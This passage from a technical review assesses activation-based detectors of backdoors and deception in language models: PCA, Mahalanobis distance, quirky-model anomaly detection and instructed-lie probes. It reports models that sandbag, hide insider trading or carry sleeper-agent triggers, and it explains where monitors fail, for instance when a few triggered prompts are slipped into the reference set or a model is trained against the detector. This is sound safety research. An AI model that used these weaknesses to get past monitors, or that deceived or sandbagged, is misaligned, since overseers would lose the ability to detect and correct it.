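| Llama-2, first backdoor | 99% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.63 |
| Llama-3, second backdoor | 4% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Llama-2, second backdoor | 19% | 0.45 | 100% | 0.85 |

The difference in PCA's results seems to come from the backdoor rather than the model, because the last row shows PCA failing on both Llama-2 and Llama-3 when they carry the same backdoor. The first version's results alone would suggest that PCA works on Llama-2 but not on Llama-3. The sign of a component cannot explain the difference, because a distance has no sign, though it might explain the difference between LatentBiopsy's two model families, where harmful prompts lay on opposite sides.

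Chaudhary and Barez call the share of flagged cases "accuracy", but it evidently counts only harmful cases, because a detector that classified every harmful and safe example correctly would have an AUROC of 1, not 0.63. The 100% in the Mahalanobis column is therefore recall, which does not directly measure false alarms.

The AUROC does set a minimum for them. Suppose that a threshold catches every harmful case and also flags a share f of the safe ones. The remaining safe examples, a share 1 − f, all score below the threshold and so below every harmful case. The AUROC must then be at least 1 − f, which means that

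f ≥ 1 − AUROC.

For the first Llama-2 backdoor, at least 37% of safe examples must have raised an alarm, compared with at least 15% for the second Llama-2 backdoor and 11% for Llama-3. At the 37% rate, if one input in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 0.3% of the alarms would be correct. A caption in the paper gives a false positive rate of 25.5% for Mahalanobis distance on Llama-2, which would be possible for the second backdoor (AUROC 0.85) but not for the first (AUROC 0.63).

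PCA scores below chance on Llama-3, but the harmful activations may still differ from the safe ones. The plots for Llama-2 show safe examples spread widely and harmful ones in a compact cluster. If such a cluster lies near the safe average, most safe examples are further from that average than the harmful ones, so a distance detector tends to rate the harmful examples as less anomalous. For example, on a single component, a tight cluster half a standard deviation from the average gives an AUROC of 0.38.

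With more components, the cluster can lie some distance from the average and still score below chance. Over ten components of equal variance, a typical safe example lies about three standard deviations from the average, because small deviations in ten directions add up. A tight cluster at 2.5 standard deviations has an AUROC of 0.21. Anyone who saw the plot could draw a boundary around the cluster, but a defender without labels has no reason to look for examples that are closer to the average than most.

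For Llama-3, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of harmful cases that PCA identified, 94.5% in one caption and 4% in the table. The caption may describe a different classifier, since it mentions a crescent-shaped boundary in the PCA plot. The discrepancy makes little difference to the verdict on PCA, because with an AUROC of 0.38, a threshold that caught 94.5% of harmful cases would also flag at least 60% of safe ones.

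Mahalanobis distance does better on the second backdoor, though how much better is somewhat uncertain. According to the later version, all normal samples were used to fit the benign distribution. If these included the safe test examples, the distances for those examples would be too small, for the reason given above, and any new example would look anomalous by comparison, whether or not it was harmful.

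Combining the detectors did not improve the AUROC. SafetyNet flags an example if any of its four detectors does, so its false alarms include those of all four. For Llama-3 activations, the AUROC was 0.89 with Mahalanobis distance alone and 0.66 with the ensemble. The later version also has a summary table that gives the ensemble 100% on every model, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.66.

How well reconstruction error detected backdoors depended on the model. On the second backdoor, the plain autoencoder flagged all harmful cases in Llama-3 (AUROC 0.76) but only 23% in Llama-2 (AUROC 0.39). The later version also used the data from Anthropic's sleeper agents, whose trigger lined up with PC1 in the original model. Average reconstruction loss on this data was 0.400 for harmful examples and 0.391 for safe ones. One possible explanation for the small difference is that the trigger shifts activations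 along a leading component, and a good reconstruction reproduces that shift. This is uncertain because Chaudhary and Barez trained new models and used attention patterns in this test.

### Detectors on "quirky" models

Backdoors with a fixed trigger word are a rather narrow test. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more detectors on a less obvious kind of misbehaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection means looking for signs that a model reached its output in an unusual way, without assuming a particular cause. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly if the prompt names a person such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it names a person such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and science questions.

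Earlier versions of these datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging unfamiliar names. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind.

1. Fine-tune the model on questions of all difficulties with all 32 names.
2. Form a trusted set from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names.
3. Fit a detector to the trusted set.
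4. Test it on the hardest quarter of the questions, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones, and measure how well it separates the two.

Every test example differs from the trusted set in difficulty, content and name. A useful detector has to ignore these differences and respond only to the switch from a correct method to a faulty one. The extra names made the task harder, as intended, and Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did worse or no better with them on every dataset except modular addition.

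The detectors combined different features with different scoring rules. Some used the activations directly. Others used attribution patching, a fast estimate of how much replacing an attention head's output would change the answer. A third group used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The scoring rules included Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it restricted to the top principal components, and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely points are packed around a given point and around its nearest neighbours. The result tables do not list the restricted variant separately.

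These detectors used only the trusted set, but Johnston and colleagues also tested some that could use the unlabelled test examples. One of them, quantum entropy, comes from SPECTRE, the defence for poisoned image data. It whitens the test data with the covariance of the trusted set, then takes the leading component of the result. The score lies between Mahalanobis distance and distance along this component. In effect, it is a PCA screen with the background removed, which is possible here because the defender has both a clean reference set and a suspect pool.

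The table gives AUROCs for activations, averaged over layers.

| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Population | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.504 | 0.566 |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.746 | 0.532 | 0.635 |
| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.481 | 0.419 | 0.443 |

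Quantum entropy did better in every row. Combining the scores from all layers raised its AUROC on some tasks (sentiment on Mistral rose from 0.746 to 0.975) and lowered it on others (population on Llama fell from 0.566 to 0.538). A detector of this kind needs a batch of test data that already contains the misbehaviour, so it suits gradual clean-up better than catching a dangerous action the first time it happens.

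No detector worked on every model and task. The clearest case is population, where both models had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, but Mahalanobis distance worked on one and was at chance on the other. The science questions are less informative. Llama had not learned the intended behaviour on them, and over 99% of the answers to the easy questions were "true", while over 99% of the answers to the hard ones were "false". Distance from the trusted set would mostly reflect that change, which affects Alice's prompts as much as Bob's.

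Changing the detector seldom helped on a difficult task. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted sparse-autoencoder features never seen in the trusted set. Attribution was less closely correlated, at 0.60, and sometimes helped a great deal. On a Mistral task about whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations, with all layers combined. On average, though, attribution did worse than activations, and simply joining the two kinds of feature did not help.

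The size of the shift mattered more. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the Alice and Bob averages by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Anthropic's sleeper agents would be well above 0.1 by the rough estimate made earlier. This fits the study's finding that a probe modelled on Anthropic's contrast pairs, but trained on common misconceptions, had an average AUROC of only 0.64 on Mistral.

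The detectors also did not depend on the answers being wrong. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and on those questions Mahalanobis distance separated his prompts from Alice's slightly better than on the questions where the two disagree (0.83 against 0.79 on Mistral, and 0.75 against 0.71 on Llama). This result is consistent with detecting unusual processing, but also with detecting only which kind of name the prompt contained, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

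Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and better tests. Later work is consistent with this. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found that Mahalanobis distance and autoencoder reconstruction performed close to chance on a language-model backdoor with a complex trigger. Their own method uses small changes to the model's weights instead of activations. It makes many such changes and checks whether the loss on a suspect example rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples. The two losses should be less closely related if the model handles the suspect example by a different mechanism. This method gave AUROCs of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, but it requires running the model many times.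 Training a model against a detector can also weaken the detector, so results on ordinary backdoored models are probably a best case.

### Harmless inputs that look anomalous

A distance detector flags unfamiliar inputs, which are mostly harmless, so it can raise false alarms even when it works as designed. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) translated ordinary safe conversations into Swahili, and Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set reduced the share to 7.6%.

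The algebra explains why so few examples can be enough. Suppose that m of the n reference examples share the same displacement δ along some direction. By the mixture formula, they add (m/n)(1 − m/n)δ² to the variance there, while their own squared score, measured from the new average, is (1 − m/n)²δ². Their contribution to D² from that direction can therefore be no more than

n/m − 1,

however large δ is. With 20 examples among 10,000, the limit is 499, which is small beside the average D² of 4,096 for a safe example in 4,096 dimensions. The same limit applies to unsafe examples. If 20 triggered prompts slip into a reference set of 10,000, a backdoor that had stood out clearly may no longer do so, even though they make up only 0.2% of the set.

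Feng and colleagues add Mahalanobis distance to a guard model, so that the system raises an alarm if a conversation looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. To test this, they trained guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, scheming and lies about the use of software tools. The guard model alone caught 39% of these failures on average. Adding the distance and a detector based on perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. They set thresholds for a low false positive rate on familiar safe conversations, so the figures do not account for false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar ones.

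## Principal components and learned probes on concepts and deception

Mahalanobis distance corrects for background variance, but safe examples alone cannot show the direction in which unsafe ones will differ, whereas labelled examples of both kinds can. If the two groups have the same covariance, a formula gives the best linear detector, and comparing that detector with PC1 shows how much the labels help.

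### The best direction for two labelled groups

Let Δ be the mean shift again and S the background covariance, the same in both groups. Along a direction w, the two averages are w·Δ apart, and the scores within each group have variance wᵀSw. If activations follow normal distributions,

AUROC = Φ(w·Δ / √(2 wᵀSw)).

The direction that maximises this is

w = S⁻¹Δ,

which statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant. To see where it comes from, rescale the space so that the background variance is 1 in every direction. The two groups are then round clouds, and the best direction is simply the line between their centres. Undoing the rescaling turns that line into S⁻¹Δ.

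In the basis of the background's principal components, the score is Σ (δₖ/vₖ)zₖ, where δₖ is the mean shift along component k, vₖ is the background variance along it and zₖ is the activation's coordinate on it. Each component adds δₖ²/vₖ to the squared separation between the groups, so for a given shift, a component with more background variance adds less. PCA, by contrast, ranks components with more variance higher.

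The difference of means uses the mean shift Δ but not the background covariance S. PC1 of a mixed pool is computed from the sum S + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, and the background and the mean shift cannot be separated using that sum alone.

For example, suppose three directions have background variances of 100, 9 and 0.25, the mean shift is (3, 0, 2), and half the pool is unsafe. The third direction then has a total variance of 1.25, about 1% of the pool's, so PCA ranks it last.

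| Detector | Direction, at length 1 | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1, mixed fit | (1.00, 0, 0.01) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | (0.83, 0, 0.55) | 3.6 | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| S⁻¹Δ | (0.004, 0, 1.00) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

The best detector has the smallest gap of the three, but almost nothing else varies along its direction. The difference of means does badly here, even when both averages are known exactly, because it points mostly along the noisy first coordinate.

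A logistic probe can learn the best direction from labelled examples. For two normal groups with a common covariance, the log-odds that x is unsafe are ΔᵀS⁻¹x plus a constant, so with enough data the probe's weights converge to S⁻¹Δ. With few examples, the probe needs a strong penalty on its weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, its weights turn towards the difference of means as the penalty grows. Which of the two detectors works better therefore depends on the amount of data and on how uneven the background is along Δ.

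### Linear artificial tomography

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) takes PC1 of the differences between randomly paired activations, each divided by its length. Wu and colleagues applied it to the activations of single tokens and combined the token scores into one score per passage.

The difference between two independent draws from a pool has exactly twice the pool's covariance, 2[S + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ], and doubling a matrix leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. Without the division, LAT on random pairs would therefore be ordinary PCA with some extra sampling error. The division gives every pair the same weight, so a few extreme activations cannot determine PC1 by themselves.

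Using labels to form the pairs doubles the mean shift's contribution to the covariance, even before any matching by topic or length. If every pair joins one positive and one negative example, in random order, the covariance of the undivided differences is ΔΔᵀ + 2S, compared with ½ΔΔᵀ + 2S for random pairs from a balanced pool. Papers that report results for "LAT" or "PCA" may mean either version, but the one with opposite pairs requires labels.

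### AxBench: 500 concepts

AxBench compares these methods on 500 concept descriptions, such as code with syntax errors. Wu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each concept on 144 examples, half of them positive. They tested on about 72 other examples per concept, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The tests also included hard negatives, passages that use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

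| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Word counts, no activations | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| LAT | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

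The difference of means and the probe did not perform significantly differently, so correcting for background variance brought no detectable gain with 144 examples. Both performed far better than PCA. LAT probably outperformed PCA because of the division by length, since nothing else in the procedure should change the direction much.

The two PCA-based methods also got substantially worse when Wu and colleagues added negatives until only about 1% of examples were positive. Some loss is unavoidable for any detector. If scores are normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 can reach an F1 of about 0.87 on balanced data and 0.39 at a 1% base rate. With an AUROC of 0.652, the best possible F1 falls from 0.68 to about 0.05 (flagging everything would score only slightly below 0.68 on balanced data).

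As noted earlier, fitting PCA to all the examples instead of only the positive ones made no significant difference, so the choice of examples can't be the main problem. Fitting it only to positives does seem to put PCA at a disadvantage in the comparison. In that case p is 1 and the term p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ is zero, so the mean shift between positives and negatives adds no variance. With all the examples, p is one half and the term is as large as it can be.

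A more likely problem is that each data point was a single token. Tokens in one passage differ in part of speech, position and other ways, and a concept may affect only a few of them. Zheng and colleagues, whose PCA plots separated harmful from harmless queries, used one activation per query and matched the queries for form and length. Averaging the activations over each passage before running PCA would have removed part of the variation between tokens, as it did for the role vectors used to derive the Assistant Axis.

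The arbitrary sign of each component may have cost PCA something too, since the description of the method has no step for choosing it.

AxBench's concepts were also arbitrary. A passing mention of a bridge is unlikely to be the largest source of variation in a model's activations, whereas the case for a PCA screen is that some unsafe behaviours might be. AxBench is good evidence that PC1 cannot replace labels for detecting a concept someone can already name. It is much weaker evidence about behaviours with a very large mean shift, like that of the sleeper agents.

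The labelled methods had an advantage unrelated to the concepts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples, while the Gemma model wrote the negatives. The positives were also in the genre that suited the concept, while the negatives were a mix of text, code and maths. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the writer or the genre. This may be why a detector using only word counts scored 0.914, and Wu and colleagues note that this baseline exploits statistical biases in generated text. The hard negatives probably remove only part of the advantage.

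Wu and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoders, which also find directions without labels, show that most of the benefit of labels came from choosing among the available directions. The mean AUROC was 0.695, close to LAT's, when they picked the autoencoder feature for each concept by its existing description, and 0.917 when they used the 144 labelled examples to pick from the same features.

### A second comparison, on hallucination and harm

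Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested LAT on subjects closer to safety. (A later version of the paper has the title *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.) Their own detector is a recursive feature machine. It trains a nonlinear predictor f on labelled activations and then computes

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

the average outer product of the predictor's gradients. The top eigenvectors of M are the directions in which a small step changes the prediction most. The method then uses M to rescale the space and repeats both steps. This is close to running PCA on gradients instead of activations, so it ranks directions by their effect on the answer. If f is linear with weights w, then M = wwᵀ and the top eigenvector is w itself.

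The table gives F1 scores on Llama 3.1 8B for methods that use a single layer.

| Test | LAT | Linear regression | Logistic probe | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers (HaluEval) | 0.808 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.917 |
| Same directions, hallucination in general | 0.629 | 0.617 | 0.244 | 0.669 |
| Text with at least one hallucination (FAVA) | 0.320 | 0.603 | 0.235 | 0.614 |
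| Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 0.667 | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.814 |
| Toxic chat messages (ToxicChat) | 0.160 | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.566 |
| Untruthful answers (TruthGen) | 0.850 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.881 |

LAT looks better here than on AxBench. It performs nearly as well as the learned detectors on TruthGen and beats the logistic probe on three of six tests. It also slightly outperformed linear regression when the directions came from question answering and the test was on general hallucination.

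Those wins are weak evidence for LAT, because F1 depends on the threshold as well as the direction. In that transfer test, the logistic probe classified 71% of examples correctly, so its F1 of 0.244 probably means that it flagged too few of them, which a different threshold might fix. If half the AgentHarm tasks were harmful, flagging all of them would score 0.667, the same as LAT. On Gemma 2 9B, LAT scored 0.034 on the same test. Linear regression was steadier, scoring between 0.669 and 0.783 on AgentHarm across three models.

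Beaglehole and colleagues used plain PCA only for steering, applying it to differences between opposite pairs. They tried to make two models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript by adding a direction to the models' activations. The PCA direction produced no valid translations.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Researchers need a model to deceive before they can label examples of deception, and they usually get it to do so by instructing it to. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) took this approach, and later studies mostly start from its method. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes that method as follows.

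1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales.
2. Put it in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at the tokens of the statement, leaving out the last five, so that the statement breaks off before it is clearly true or false.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came first.

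Both groups contain the same words, so the probe can't rely on the content of the statement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on situations quite unlike the training data, including one where a model hid insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROCs in such tests were above 0.96.

The probe also flagged some completely honest responses. Later work found that similar probes often flag fiction and role-play. One investigation of a similar detector concluded that it mostly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Flagging fiction would be a serious fault in a chat product, where people often ask for stories.

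Natarajan and colleagues applied the same pair of instructions to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten deception datasets, where its mean AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a dataset that pressures models to contradict facts they know. An AUROC of 0.374 means that honest answers usually score higher than lies. In one such case, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe gives high scores to truth-telling in a role that calls for lying.

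Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In each case the activations contained a direction that separated lies from honest answers. The problem was that training on instructed lies had given the probe a different direction.

To test whether better instructions would help, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the mean AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. In a fairer check on synthetic examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance.

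They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But probes that had only learned to recognise the instruction's effect on later tokens would show the same pattern.

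Perfect scores on small tests are also inconclusive. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for every combination of subjects when a probe was trained on 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, and tested on others, such as science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

### Models fine-tuned to give wrong answers

Another way to get labelled examples is to train models to show the behaviour. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest versions knew the truth, so they are dishonest only in a loose sense.

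Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model. On the models before fine-tuning, probes that separated correct answers from wrong ones reached an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84.

A control experiment makes the near-perfect scores much less impressive. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could also tell those copies apart, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning leaves detectable traces in a model's activations, so a probe that compares two separately trained models can learn to identify which model the activations came from.

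Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the cosine between the two directions averages less than 0.05. This is not convincing, because each fine-tuning run presumably leaves its own fingerprint, including the runs that produced the honest and dishonest versions. Two unrelated fingerprints would be nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the cosine would be low even if the "honesty" direction were just another fingerprint. A better test would compare several honest versions with several dishonest ones and check the probe on versions not used to train it.

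At the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 even though the averages of the two versions were only about 0.05 apart, in activations with a typical length of 31. By the mixture formula, that gap adds less than 0.001 to the variance, so PCA would almost certainly rank its direction near the bottom. This is a real-model example of the low-variance direction in the three-coordinate example. Such sensitivity is also a drawback, because a probe will use any difference that goes with the labels, however tiny or irrelevant.

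In the study's PCA plots, the activations of Qwen2.5 7B lay almost along a single line at the plotted layers, while those of Gemma 2 9B spread widely over the first two components. The probe scored 1.000 on both models. The share of variance explained by PC1 is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe can separate two groups.

When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on all five models, and Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface wording. But on four of the models, the same kind of probe transferred to exam questions in subjects such as chemistry and philosophy with an AUROC above 0.99. This is hard to reconcile with Zolfaghari's conclusion, because those questions share even less wording with the originals than a paraphrase does. Something else about the paraphrase test may have differed, but both results are reasons not to treat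 the direction as a general sign of dishonesty.

### Choosing among components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 15 on role-playing scenarios with honest and deceptive answers, and kept the first 100 principal components. They then trained deception probes on different subsets of these components, always with the role-playing labels, and tested the probes on scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

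| Input to the probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with labels from the test scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is an upper limit, since it uses labels that a defender facing a new kind of deception would not have. Taking the same number of components in order of variance scored far lower on these two tests. It matched the chosen components on a second insider-trading test, but there the probe on full activations already scored 0.874. The useful components were therefore among the first 100, but their rank within those 100 did not identify them.

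Labels alone also failed to identify the components that transfer. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components on which a role-playing probe relied most, the probe did about as poorly as with full activations. When they kept those that best separated the classes in the test scenario, it fell below chance on sandbagging. This makes sense because a component transfers only if the mean shift along it has the same sign in both settings. If deceptive answers score high on a component in role-play and low in sandbagging, a probe trained on role-play will give that component the wrong sign for sandbagging.

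The middle row shows the result of a low-effort way to make that choice. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the eight highest and eight lowest examples on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. The experiment is small, with one model and one training set, and it uses PCA as a set of coordinates for a labelled probe, not as a detector.

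Mahadik and Skapars instead computed their components from the averaged activations of deceptive and honest characters. They also computed one set of components from deceptive and sycophantic characters together. Probes restricted to this combined set often transferred better between deception and sycophancy datasets than probes on raw activations, and the gains were largest where the raw probes had done worst. Adding more characters did not always help.

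### How many labels it takes

No published study seems to measure how many labels a probe needs before it outperforms PCA on the same data. Wu and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 6 to 144 for one of their labelled methods and found that its performance levelled off. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained probes on 2 to 1,024 examples, but its aim was to compare them with probes on autoencoder features. For harmful requests, Llorente-Saguer's difference of means needed only about 50 examples of each kind.

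A rough calculation gives the likely range. Suppose that the background variance is 1 in each of d dimensions, and compute the difference of means from m labelled examples of each kind. Sampling error adds about 2d/m to its squared length, so the cosine between the estimate and the true mean shift is

|Δ| / √(|Δ|² + 2d/m).

The AUROC on new examples is Φ(c|Δ|/√2), where c is this cosine. The table shows how many examples the difference of means needs in 4,096 dimensions to beat an AUROC of 0.652, PCA's average on AxBench.

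| Mean shift, in standard deviations | AUROC with unlimited labels | Labelled examples needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | over 0.9999 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 170 |

Real activations have much of their variance in fewer directions, so these numbers are only a guide. The comparison also changes if PC1 happens to lie along the mean shift, because PC1 is then already close to the best detector and labels add little beyond the sign. But with a shift as large as the one estimated for the sleeper agents, a single labelled pair would do nearly as well as PC1.

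A language model can write labelled examples cheaply. Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 examples at about $0.008 per concept. Real examples of misbehaviour in a deployed model are harder to get because someone has to find them. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, collecting 32 deceptive examples means checking about 32,000 responses, with some other way of telling whether the model deceived in each one. Written or instructed examples avoid that search, but Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained on them can score 0.98 on one kind of deception and no better than chance on another.
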